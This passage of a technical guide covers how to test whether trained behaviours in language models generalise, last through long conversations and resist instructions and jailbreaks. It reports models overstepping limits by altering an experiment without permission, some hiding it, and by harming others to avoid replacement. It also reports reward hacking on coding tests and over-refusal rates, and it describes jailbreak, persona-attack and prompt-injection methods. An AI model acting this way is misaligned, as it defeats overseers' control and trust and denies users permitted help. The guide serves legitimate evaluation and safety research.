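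New scenarios are a better check. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) includes one in which an AI agent at a laboratory has objected to an experiment, but the team has decided to go ahead. Claude Opus 4.8 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 5 of 20 runs, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 8 of 20. Both told the team what they had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 runs and hid it in 11 of them.

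These figures don't measure how often the models would do this in ordinary use, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produce failures and refined this one partly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only 20 runs, the 95% interval around 5 in 20 is also wide, from about 11% to 47%. But the result does show that a model can score perfectly on the blackmail test and still take unauthorised action in a different situation.

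### Identical fine-tuning, different values

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that the training examples may not determine which behaviour carries over to new situations. A model spec is a developer's written description of how its model should behave. The researchers wrote two specs that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One spec attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other to a liking for American things.

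One study generated documents discussing two specs, one about affordability and one about America, and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on each set. It then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper items when asked about art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on the America documents took more pro-American positions when asked about economic and cultural policy. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect, so the full effect required both the documents and the conversations.

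New questions about cheese would probably not have distinguished the two models, since both had learned the same preferences from the same conversations. To find out what a model has learned, a developer needs prompts on which the possible explanations predict different answers. Suppose all the hedged training examples concern obscure people. The model may have learned to hedge when there is little evidence, or just to hedge about obscure people. A developer could test which by asking about well-documented facts about obscure people and disputed claims about famous ones. More disputed claims about obscure people would not help, because both explanations predict that the model will hedge.

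Li and colleagues then applied the method to agentic misalignment. The fine-tuning data were single-turn conversations, but in the tests the model worked as a company's email agent, discovered that it might be replaced, and had a chance to prevent this by doing harm. Training on spec documents before fine-tuning reduced the average misalignment rate from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning, without the documents, reduced the rates to 48% and 14% respectively. With much more fine-tuning data, this simpler method caught up on Qwen3-32B, but both rates were then close to zero, so the test could no longer distinguish the methods.

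A spec with five rules and no explanations led some models to twist the rules to justify harmful actions. On Qwen2.5-32B, adding explanations of the rules reduced this from 20% to 2%, while adding a similar amount of text giving more detailed rules reduced it to 12%.

Google DeepMind adapted the approach to Gemini 3 Flash. Its chat data improved results on all four held-out safety tests, and its documents improved results on most of them, though for many weeks the team got no benefit from documents. Early versions of the model could describe the intended traits well when asked but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Asking a model to state its principles is therefore a poor substitute for testing it in situations where they apply.

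### OpenAI's beneficial-trait experiment

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) ran a much larger set of held-out tests. They wrote descriptions of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A model then generated realistic conversations that tested these traits in 12 fields, each with its own grading criteria. The researchers trained one model on a standard reinforcement-learning mix with 5% replaced by these conversations, and a second on the standard mix alone, using the same starting point and amount of computation. Comparing these two models, rather than comparing the first with π0, separates the effect of the new data from the effect of more training.

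On held-out conversations of the same kind, covering seven of the traits, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 and the comparison model scored 0.406. The researchers then used 53 evaluations of deception, reward hacking, safety and health that others inside and outside OpenAI had built separately from the training data. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for running many tests, which a later section explains, 30 of the gains were statistically significant. The model did significantly worse on three evaluations.

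Since the training covered 12 fields, some of it might have overlapped with the evaluations. To check, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained one model on trait conversations with all health and science material removed, and it still improved on health evaluations. They trained another only on health conversations, and it beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Of those gains, 14 were significant. On impossible coding tasks, where the only way to pass is to cheat, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its small gain on a general misalignment test could easily have been chance.

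Another control shows that the conversations alone didn't produce the effect. The control model was trained on the same conversations but rewarded for ordinary helpfulness and instruction-following. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven.

The health-only result is strong evidence that the improvement extended to other subjects, but it is less clear how far it extended to other behaviours. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a coding test for reward hacking and a conversation that tests truthfulness look very different but may both depend on a general tendency to be honest. They regard this as part of their hypothesis, because they aim to train a broad tendency. However, it means a developer can't treat success on 44 evaluations as 44 independent confirmations.

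The gains were also smaller on more realistic prompts. Sixteen of the evaluations used privacy-protected data from real use of OpenAI's products. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these, but by only 3.6 points on average, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. This may be because the model detects artificial tests and behaves better in them, or because ordinary conversations leave less room for improvement.

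More frequent refusals explain only part of the gain. On the alignment evaluations, the trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the time and the comparison model 13.2%. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore looked only at prompts that neither model refused, and found an average gain of 0.110 across 20 evaluations. The gain averaged 0.20 on the seven trait evaluations, which are closest to the training material, and 0.06 on the other 13. On several of those 13, including the evaluations for scheming and deceptive reasoning, it was close to zero.

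### Laboratories testing their own models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ran most of these tests on their own models. They chose the evaluations, set up the graders and decided which experiments to publish. Each has a commercial interest in showing that its safety training works. Outsiders cannot repeat the evaluations that use private data, and these evaluations are some of the most realistic.

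There are good reasons to take the results seriously. The OpenAI study gave both of its models the same tests and graders, so a lenient grader would have raised both scores, though it could still distort the comparison if it favoured the style that the trait training produced. OpenAI also published the midtraining experiment that mostly failed. Google DeepMind got gains from methods that researchers at a competitor had developed, and reported how hard it was to get the document training working. Li and colleagues used open models and released their code, so anyone with enough computing power can check the cheese result.

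Research from outside the laboratories can also lack independence. Brazilek and Tidmarsh work at a separate organisation, but they wrote both the training data and the main test. The best evidence would come from a group that had no part in the training and wrote new tests after the training had finished. Until more such evidence exists, the finding that some training carries over to different situations is better supported than the size of any particular gain.

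### Testing for over-application

All the tests above use situations where the developer wants the behaviour, so a model that shows it everywhere would pass many of them. When Google DeepMind tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification of vague requests, the model began asking for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

Each training example was reasonable by itself, but they all contained a vague request followed by a clarifying question. Nothing in the data penalised a model for asking every time, and always asking is simpler to learn than asking only when the request is vague. The same will happen with hedging if all the training prompts have weak evidence. The obvious fix is to include prompts with strong evidence and answers without hedging. Google DeepMind built a tool that looks for patterns across the whole dataset before training, since people reading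 one example at a time are unlikely to notice them.

Matched prompts are a good way to test for over-application. The developer writes two versions of each prompt, as alike as possible except that the behaviour is appropriate in only one. For hedging, one version might ask whether a newly marketed herbal supplement interacts with the blood thinner warfarin, and the other whether aspirin does. Doctors have known for decades that aspirin does, so only the first question calls for hedging. Because the subject and phrasing are nearly the same, a model can't get both right by always hedging about medicine.

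Suppose the developer writes 200 such pairs. The adapted model hedges on 92% of the thin-evidence prompts and 15% of the solid-evidence ones, while the reference model hedges on 10% of each. The gap between the two rates has grown from zero to 77 percentage points, so the model has learned to distinguish the two cases. A model that always or never hedged would have a gap of zero.

Whether a 15% rate of needless hedging is acceptable depends on how often users ask each kind of question. If 100 out of every 1,000 questions have thin evidence, the adapted model hedges usefully on 92 of those and needlessly on 135 of the other 900, so most of its hedges are needless despite the 92% adoption rate. The reference model hedged needlessly on 90, so the training has added 82 useful hedges and 45 needless ones. If half the questions have thin evidence, about 86% of the adapted model's hedges are useful.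 Useful and needless hedges are equally common when about 14% of questions have thin evidence.

Judge errors matter more for the 15% than for the 92%. The judge in the previous section's example catches 95% of real hedges and wrongly flags 10% of other responses. Correcting for those errors would change the 92% to about 96% and the 15% to about 6%, so more than half of the apparent over-application would be judge error. The uncorrected 15% also has a sampling error of about five points either way. The developer should read the 30 flagged responses before changing the training data, since reading them takes very little time.

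The two rates don't determine how often the model handles both versions of a pair correctly, which could be anywhere from 77% to 85% of pairs depending on where the 30 needless hedges fall. If the model hedges on both versions of a pair, it is probably reacting to the subject. Hedging only on the solid-evidence version means it has misjudged the evidence, which more plain answers in the training data may not fix.

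Matched prompts stay close to the subject of the training and will miss some effects, so the developer also needs a sample of ordinary requests unrelated to the behaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked everyday chat conversations and found that the trait-trained model refused in 2.7% of them, compared with 1.5% for the comparison model. This is an 80% increase, though only 12 more refusals per 1,000 conversations, and it would produce a great many extra refusals in an assistant used by millions of people.

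A model can also over-apply the behaviour more as prompts get further from its training data, as Yang and colleagues' honesty-trained model did on an unfamiliar question set. Each new subject or format in the held-out tests therefore needs its own prompts where the behaviour is unwanted. For a model trained to hedge that will also work as a coding agent, these could include routine edits where the tests pass and the user wants only a plain report that the change is done.

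## Whether the behaviour lasts through long conversations

Most of the adoption rates so far come from short exchanges, but people talk to assistants for dozens of turns, and a coding agent can work for thousands of steps. A model that hedges about an uncertain drug interaction in its first answer may state it as fact in its thirtieth. Researchers use the term persona drift for a shift away from a model's usual or assigned character during a conversation.

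### Building a multi-turn test

Testing a model over a long conversation requires user messages, which can be scripted or simulated. With a scripted user, the developer writes every message in advance, so all models receive the same ones, but the script can stop making sense if a model answers unexpectedly. A simulated user, as in Bloom and Petri, can respond to what the model says, but each model has a different conversation, so a difference in the models' behaviour may come from the simulated user. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, repeated their experiment with three models playing the user. For some case studies, they also recorded the user's messages from one conversation and replayed them under different conditions, which didn't badly disrupt the flow.

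The developer asks a probe, a question that calls for the target behaviour, at fixed turns such as 1, 5, 15 and 30. If the probe is part of the conversation, the model's answer can affect everything that follows. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long coding sessions, avoids this by copying the conversation at the chosen point, asking the probe in the copy, and discarding the copy. This also makes it possible to use the same probes at every point.

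The developer runs the same probes in a fresh conversation to get a starting rate, and runs the reference model through the same long conversation as a control. Suppose the adapted model hedges on 90% of probes in a fresh conversation and 70% at turn 30, while the reference model's rate rises from 10% to 30%. The adapted model's rate has fallen by 20 points, but the effect of training, measured as the gap between the two models, has halved from 80 points to 40.

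### Adoption by turn and unbroken conversations

Adoption by turn is the adoption rate calculated separately at each turn. A second measure is the share of conversations with no failure so far. If a model fails with probability h at every turn, and failures are independent, the share still unbroken after t turns is

$$S(t)=(1-h)^t$$

If h = 2%, S(30) = 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. Adoption measured at each turn would stay at 98%, but about 45% of users would have seen at least one failure by turn 30.

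Failures often aren't independent, because some conversations are harder than others. Suppose the model fails 20% of the time at each turn in a tenth of conversations, perhaps the emotional ones, and never fails in the rest. The average failure rate is 2% per turn, but about 90% of conversations are unbroken after 30 turns. Failures also cluster if the model copies its own earlier lapses. Over 30 turns, a 2% failure rate at every turn can leave anywhere from 40% of conversations unbroken (if every failure falls in a different conversation) to 98% (if the same conversations fail every time). The developer should therefore count unbroken conversations directly.

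Judge errors accumulate in this count. If a judge misses 5% of real hedges, independently at each turn, a model that never failed would appear to have only 21% of its conversations unbroken after 30 turns. Reading the first recorded failure in each conversation would catch most of these errors.

Conversations also end at different times, which developers usually account for with the Kaplan–Meier estimator. At each turn, the developer divides the number of first failures by the number of conversations still running without an earlier failure, then subtracts the result from one. The product of these figures up to a given turn estimates the probability that the behaviour lasts through that turn. The estimate will be too high if users tend to leave just before the model would have failed.

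### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues measured drift in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) using their activations, the numbers a network computes while producing text. They recorded each model's activations as it played up to 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost. They subtracted the average activations for the characters from the average when the model behaved normally, which gave a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis indicates how close its internal state is to its default state as an assistant.

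The researchers ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains. In coding and writing, the models drifted slightly but stayed within their usual range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they moved much further from the assistant end. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users.

The drift depended on what users said, not just on how long the conversation lasted. The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variance in the position of the next response, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous response. A downward curve may therefore mean that users' messages became more emotional or philosophical over the conversation. A test consisting of thirty turns of routine coding questions could miss a weakness that would appear after a single personal disclosure.

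Lu and colleagues tested how a model's position on the axis relates to its behaviour, which the axis does not measure. They asked models to play various characters, recorded the models' positions, and then asked harmful questions. Models further from the assistant end tended to give more harmful answers. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15–27% of the variance. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The models in this experiment moved away from the assistant end because of role-play instructions, not long conversations.

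Ding and colleagues also found that pushing Qwen 3 32B's activations back towards the assistant end of the axis after a coding session did not make its answers more assistant-like. They adjusted only one layer, whereas Lu and colleagues needed to adjust several at once to get useful effects. Still, a developer training a model to hedge should treat the axis as a possible warning sign and measure the hedging itself.

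### ContextEcho's coding sessions

ContextEcho measures drift in what models write. Its main comparison uses a real session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that lasted 1,242 turns and 9,643 agent steps. At up to 12 points in the session, Ding and colleagues gave 23 models from ten organisations a long stretch of the transcript and asked them five questions, such as what their favourite programming language was. A judge scored each answer from 0, for flatly claiming a personal preference or experience, to 3, for answering as an assistant and saying it has none. The drift gap is the average score after meaningless filler of the same length minus the average score after the real transcript.

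The gap between the scores after filler and after the real session was at least 0.30 points for 17 of the 23 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the largest gaps, scoring 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the real session. Knowing a model's developer, or whether it was a reasoning model, did not help predict the size of the gap. A small gap can mean that a model kept its assistant manner, as with Llama 3.3 70B, which scored about 2.6 in both conditions. It can also mean that the model had little of that manner to lose, as with Claude Opus 4.1, which scored about 0.9 in both.

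The change usually came early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single agent step, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap at step 5 but reached 0.68 by step 25. In a larger experiment with Claude Sonnet 5 and 57 donated sessions, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly afterwards. Shuffled transcripts and transcripts of unrelated sessions had about the same effect as the real history.

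The models were reading a transcript that Claude had produced, so these results don't quite show models losing their own behaviour over time. A GPT or Gemini model may have picked up Claude's manner instead. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested all 23 models on the models' own sessions.

The size of the drift also depends on the judge. Across the 57 sessions, the average gap was 0.17 with the main judge, but ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 across five judges. The judges agreed more on which models drifted most. In a September 2026 extension, the gap also varied widely among newer models, from 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 to 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

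A mechanical test avoids the problem of judges. Ding and colleagues asked models to reply with one command, without an introduction or formatting, and checked the replies with a simple program. Four Anthropic models complied 18 to 53 percentage points less often after real sessions than after filler. One of them, Opus 4.1, had shown no drift on the questions about itself, so a developer can't assume that one behaviour will last because another does.

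#### Compaction and reminders

When a session approaches the limit of what a model can read, the agent's software often compacts it by replacing older turns with a summary. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by only −0.03 on average, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.02. Ding and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat changes within 0.08 as negligible. That margin is about half the average gap, so the result rules out a full reset of the drift but not a substantial reduction.

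A reminder of about 78 tokens had a much larger effect. It consisted of a statement that the model was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, and one example of a correctly formatted reply. In ten sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, it raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.91, and the effect remained strong about 100 messages later. Exchanges with the same structure but unrelated content raised the score to between 1.90 and 2.16, so any brief, orderly interruption seems to help somewhat. Stating the reminder's instructions twice, without the example, worked slightly better than the reminder itself, raising the score to 2.99.

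The near-perfect scores are weak evidence that the original behaviour had returned, because the reminder told the model not to claim preferences and several of the test questions then asked for them. The scores show only that the model could still follow a recent instruction late in a session. A developer should first measure durability without reminders, since a reminder partly replaces the trained behaviour with a prompted one.

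### Trained-in and prompted behaviour

There is little direct evidence on whether training makes a behaviour last longer than prompting does. *Point of Order* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2025) simulated public meetings in which models played real judges, school board members and councillors. Some models had only a prompt describing the person, while others were also fine-tuned on transcripts of that person's meetings. A classifier guessed who was speaking, and the researchers compared its accuracy in the first and last tenths of each simulation. The average change in accuracy, ignoring direction, was 0.128 for the prompted models and 0.080 for the fine-tuned ones.

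Fine-tuning reduced the change in 12 of 18 matched comparisons, which is modest evidence in favour of training. If each comparison were a coin toss, a result at least that favourable would occur about 12% of the time. The fine-tuned speakers often became easier to recognise as the meeting went on, which counts as drift here but is hardly a failure. The models saw only the last 1,024 tokens of the conversation, so the experiment doesn't test what happens as the context grows.

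Prompted behaviour fades, and reminders slow this down. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had four models play a student with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. After every four turns, four AI judges rated the student's symptoms without seeing the persona description. Repeating the full description during the conversation reduced the rate of drift by 35–38% compared with no intervention, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22–27%. The rate fell by 87% when a monitoring model wrote instructions for the particular symptoms that had drifted. But the monitoring model worked from the same ratings that the researchers used to measure drift, so its instructions were tailored to the measure used to evaluate them.

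To compare training with prompting for hedging, a developer could run the same conversations with the adapted model, without a special prompt, and with the reference model, with the written principle in its system prompt. Each model should also answer the probes in a fresh conversation to give a starting adoption rate, because a method that starts higher may end higher even if its effect fades faster.

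### Why behaviour drifts

One proposed cause of drift is that the system prompt becomes a smaller part of the context as a conversation lengthens, and so may have less influence. Leins and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kenneth Li and colleagues that found significant drift within eight rounds and suggested this explanation. It applies more naturally to prompted behaviour than to trained behaviour, which doesn't depend on an instruction in the context. The models in the Assistant Axis conversations had no system prompt and drifted anyway. ContextEcho can't show how much length matters, because it subtracts the score measured after equally long filler, which removes any general effect of length.

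There is more direct evidence for imitation. Language models tend to continue the patterns in the text they read, including its style. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates between models. When a model debated a copy of itself, its responses settled into a style particular to that model. When different models debated, they moved towards each other's styles to different degrees. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed little, and other models picked up its habits, such as commenting on the debate itself. GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. Imitation might also preserve a trained behaviour, since a model that has hedged in ten earlier answers can imitate them.

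The third suspected cause is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. In one of Lu and colleagues' case studies, Qwen at first hedged about whether it was aware. The user kept objecting, and later mentioned that relatives were worried. By then Qwen was assuring the user that they weren't losing touch with reality. The user's pressure seems to have made Qwen express less doubt, but this is a single conversation that the researchers set up to explore drift, and its subject tends to cause drift anyway. Deliberate attempts to break a behaviour apply stronger pressure and need to be tested separately.

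A developer could test these explanations by editing a recorded conversation and asking the same probe question at the end of each version. Replacing the model's earlier hedged answers with unhedged ones, without changing the user's messages, would test whether the model imitates its own earlier answers. Removing the user's objections would test for pressure to agree, and adding neutral text would test for the effect of length. If the unhedged answers caused most of the decline in hedging, it would make sense to train on conversations in which the assistant resumes hedging after giving such answers.

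## Whether the behaviour withstands conflicting instructions, jailbreaks and further training

Before testing a trained behaviour, the developer has to decide who may switch it off, because a behaviour should sometimes stop when someone asks. If a user writing a pub quiz wants one-word answers without caveats, a model trained to hedge should normally comply, since hedging is a default that the user is entitled to change. A rule against helping people build weapons should hold whatever the user says.

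An instruction hierarchy resolves conflicts between instructions by ranking the sources of the text a model reads. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) ranks the system message first, then the message from the application's developer, then the user's message, and last the output of tools, such as web pages. The model follows a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with everything ranked above it. For example, a user can turn off hedging on medical questions if nobody ranked above the user has mentioned hedging, but not if the application's developer requires it.

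To score this, the developer measures the adoption rate under three conditions: with no instruction about the behaviour (a₀), after a legitimate instruction to stop (a_L), and after an illegitimate one (a_I). Then

$$\text{yield score}=1-\frac{a_L}{a_0},\qquad \text{hold score}=\frac{a_I}{a_0}$$

Suppose the model hedges on 90% of thin-evidence prompts by default, on 18% after the user asks it to stop, and on 72% after it reads a web page containing an instruction to stop. The user's request removes 80% of the hedging, and 80% of the hedging remains after the web page's instruction, so both scores are 80%. Measuring a default habit requires both scores, while measuring a safety rule that nobody may override requires only the hold score.

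A model that ignored every instruction would have a perfect hold score and a yield score of zero. The quiz writer couldn't use it, and its developer couldn't correct it with a prompt. A model that refuses everything also gets a perfect hold score on a safety rule, so the earlier tests for over-application are still needed. Because both scores are ratios, a model that hedges on only 5% of prompts can score well on either, so a₀ should be reported with them.

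### Which instruction wins

A simple test is to put an instruction to stop hedging in the developer's message, the user's message or a retrieved document. If hedging is a default habit, the model should stop hedging in the first two cases and continue in the third.

Models are worse at resisting conflicting text from tools than at keeping to a system message. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. On average, the models kept to the system message 84.6% of the time when a user's request conflicted with it, and resisted text from a tool 69.6% of the time when it conflicted with the user's task. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% on conflicts with users and 61.2% on those with tool text, so a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

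Models resisted 80.3% of embedded instructions to disclose information, but only 49.8% of those to change the language, wording or layout of the answer. Hedging is largely a matter of wording, so a model that protects private data might still drop its hedges if a web page contains an instruction to sound certain.

A model may fail because it can't do the task, regardless of which instruction it prioritises. To check for this, McCauley and colleagues ran 365 scenarios without a conflict, and the models passed more than 96% of them. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) controls for this more tightly by running each task with and without the conflicting instruction and measuring how much performance drops.

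The opposite error is refusing when there is no conflict. Guo and colleagues test for it by editing the higher-ranked instruction to permit the request. For example, the system message contains a password marked as not confidential, and a refusal to reveal it counts as a failure. They trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning against a model that generated attacks. Its score for following the developer over the user rose from 0.83 to 0.95. On an over-refusal test built from another group's tasks, its score barely changed (0.91 before, 0.90 after), so the gain didn't come from refusing more. But its win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat fell from 0.71 to 0.66.

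The reference model may itself have no reliable instruction hierarchy. Of the eight models in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), some favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and others were unaffected by where the instruction appeared. Those tests used conflicts over formatting and style, which a program can check, and the results may not apply to safety rules. The lack of a reliable hierarchy matters more when models work together. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes an incident in which some agents treated messages from other agents as permission to override their system instructions.

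### Personas from training, prompts and steering

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tested whether a trained persona lasts better than one created by a system prompt or activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations as it generates text. They used 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones, and three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each persona, they wrote about ten first-person statements. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the small model to prefer a larger model's in-character answers to its own. Finally, they trained the small model on 12,000 reflections and conversations that it had generated in character.

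The researchers made eight adversarial versions of a set of 500 prompts, each with a different instruction to drop any role-play and answer naturally. A classifier then predicted which of the 11 personas each response came from. The researchers scored the classifier by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of its predictions for a persona that are right) and recall (the share of that persona's responses it identifies). A high F1 means the persona is still recognisable.

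Models given a persona through a system prompt often reverted to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Steering held up much better on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, but poorly on Qwen 2.5 7B. Training held up best on average across the three models, and adding the stage with reflections and conversations worked better than DPO alone. Steered responses were sometimes exaggerated to the point of incoherence. An AI judge found the trained models' responses more coherent in 78% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the model.

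The system prompts may have done badly partly because the persona was in the system message and the instruction to drop it came from the user. *How Language Models Choose Sides* reports that Llama 3.1 8B usually follows the user when the two conflict.

The adversarial instructions asked for the model's natural manner, and a model whose natural manner has become sarcastic can obey by being sarcastic. The trained models' success is therefore good evidence that training changed the default, but weak evidence about whether a sarcastic model would stop if a user asked it to. For a hedging model, the yield score measures this. The classifier also had to choose one of the 11 personas, with no option for "none", so a faint trace of the persona may have been enough for a correct guess.

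A second experiment tested whether the trained model keeps its persona when a conversation starts out of character. The original model wrote the first answer, and the trained model then responded to a request for more detail. F1 was 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma, compared with 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84 after DPO alone. Training a model on its own in-character writing seems to make it less likely to imitate an earlier answer in a different style.

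### Personas that push towards harm

In OpenAI's beneficial-trait study, discussed above, Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested how the model behaves when a prompt steers it towards bad behaviour. They put a persona prompt before the conversations in five health and mental-health evaluations. One persona encouraged inaccurate and overconfident medical guidance, another encouraged forbidden responses about mental health, and a third encouraged careful, safety-conscious guidance.

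| Prompt | Comparison model | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Harmful medical persona | 0.144 | about 0.336 |
| Harmful mental-health persona | 0.184 | about 0.423 |
| Helpful medical persona | 0.483 | about 0.548 |

Under the harmful medical persona, the trait-trained model kept about 74% of its score and the comparison model kept about 36%. The trait-trained model's score fell by 0.132 less than the comparison model's (95% interval 0.052 to 0.212). The trait-trained model also refused more often, which might explain some of the difference, since a model that declines a medical question gives no bad advice.

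The helpful persona tested whether the trained model had simply stopped responding to prompts. It raised both models' scores by about 0.09, so prompts could still steer the trained model. However, this persona called for the same careful behaviour that the training had rewarded. A harder test would be a legitimate instruction that goes against the trained habit, such as a doctor asking for a short answer without the usual warnings.

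Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, used training with random rewards as a control, which the OpenAI persona experiment lacked. Singh trained Gemma-2-27B by reinforcement learning on a repeated game in which two players choose whether to cooperate. One version got an extra reward for moral actions, and an AI judge scored the quality of another version's moral reasoning from 0 to 4. Singh tested the models on 205 short stories, each with four possible actions rated for harm, deception and similar faults. Singh also used five persona attacks to try to change the model's choice: an appeal to practical results, an appeal to expert authority, role-play as a fictional character, an argument that ordinary morality does harm, and a direct order to suspend ethics.

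The table gives the average increase in the fault score under attack, where a smaller increase means a more durable model.

| Training | Average increase under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.175 |
| Reward for moral actions | 0.045 |
| Reward for moral reasoning | 0.030 |
| Random reward, attacks included in training | 0.168 |
| Random reward, no attacks in training | 0.177 |

Exposure to attacks in training seems neither necessary nor sufficient to make a model durable. All the morally rewarded models in this table had seen attack personas in a quarter of their training episodes, but a model with the same exposure and random rewards was hardly more durable than the untrained one. In a smaller experiment with 30 stories and no attacks in training, rewarding moral reasoning still reduced the average increase from 0.162 to 0.031.

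The random-reward control shows that the reward needs some consistent structure, but not that the structure has to be moral. A judge that consistently rewarded clear, methodical reasoning about any subject might have had a similar effect, and Singh lists the lack of a control for this as a limitation. Nobody checked the judge's scores against human moral judgements.

Role-play as a named character remained a weakness, raising the fault score of the model rewarded for reasoning from 0.045 to 0.167, while the other four attacks each raised it by less than 0.01. This increase barely shows in the averages, so results need to be reported separately for each class of attack. The training also reduced accuracy on a set of ethics questions from 78% to between 67% and 68%. Results on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model were in the same direction, but those on Llama 3.1 8B were too noisy to support a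 conclusion.

Singh put the attacks in the system message, which ranks highest in OpenAI's instruction hierarchy. A model is right to resist a system message when following it would cause serious harm, but resisting an instruction to drop a default habit like hedging would count as a failure.

### Attack success rate

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model break its safety rules. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of forbidden requests for which a judge counts the model's response as a successful attack. For the hedging model, the equivalent is the share of normally hedged prompts on which an illegitimate instruction removes the hedge, which is one minus the hold score.

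Most attacks get several attempts at each request, and a request counts as broken if any attempt succeeds. The chance of at least one success in K independent attempts, each with probability p, is one minus the earlier formula for unbroken conversations:

$$P(\text{success within }K)=1-(1-p)^K$$

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of p = 1%, for which at least one of 90 attempts succeeds about 60% of the time. As with conversations, clustering changes the result. An attack that always worked on 1% of requests and never on the others would still succeed on only 1% of requests, however often the attacker tried.

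Sending a harmful request repeatedly can get a model to comply without any jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an old open model, 100 times each in their original wording. No request succeeded when the model gave only one response to each. With 100 responses, an AI judge found at least one harmful answer for 50% of the requests, while one of the researchers read the responses informally and put the figure at about 42%. A refusal on the first attempt is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

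The choice of judge can affect the attack success rate (ASR) more than the choice of attack. Across three models, attacks that translated requests into less common languages had an ASR of 96.0% when a program counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when an AI judge checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. Many of the responses the program counted merely translated the request back into English. Judge errors also accumulate over attempts, as they do over turns. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, a model that never complies will have an ASR of about 63% after 100 attempts.

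ASR also doesn't measure how much effort an attack takes. As *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out, an attack that succeeds on its first query counts the same as one that succeeds on its last allowed query. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per request by the ASR to get the average effort per success. Suppose an attacker makes an average of 5 queries per request on the reference model and succeeds on 50% of requests, but makes 18 on the adapted model and succeeds on 9%. The average number of queries per success rises from 10 to 200.

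Comparisons between attacks are often unfair because, according to *Fair ASR* (2026), many evaluations leave each attack with its original budget. In one experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat one based on nested fiction by 64% to 32%. When they limited both attacks to five responses per request and cut the rewriting attack from five lines of search to one, it lost by 16% to 66%. The clearest way to compare π with π0 is to plot each model's ASR against the number of attempts, using the same attacks, sampling settings and judge for both.

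#### What a fixed set of attacks can miss

Developers often collect attack prompts once and run them on every new model. This makes models easy to compare, but a real attacker can try every prompt in the set and then invent new ones or adapt to the model's replies. Adding attacks can lower but never raise the share of requests on which the behaviour withstands all of them. So if the judge is accurate, the share measured with a fixed set is an upper bound on robustness for those requests.

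Tests with fixed prompts can overstate how well a model resists attacks. Before its extra training, GPT-5-Mini followed the higher-ranked instruction 84.1% of the time on average across the 16 benchmarks that Guo and colleagues used, but only 63.8% of the time when human testers adapted their attacks to it. After training, the figures were 94.1% and 88.2%. The tasks differed, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap, but fixed prompts alone would probably have made the original model look much safer than it was.

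A fixed set of attacks can also bias the comparison between π and π0. If π was trained on attacks similar to those in the set, it may have learned to recognise them, and its score will then overstate its robustness by more than π0's does. Including some attacks that adapt to each model, with the same budget for both, reduces this problem.

### The same attack under different system prompts

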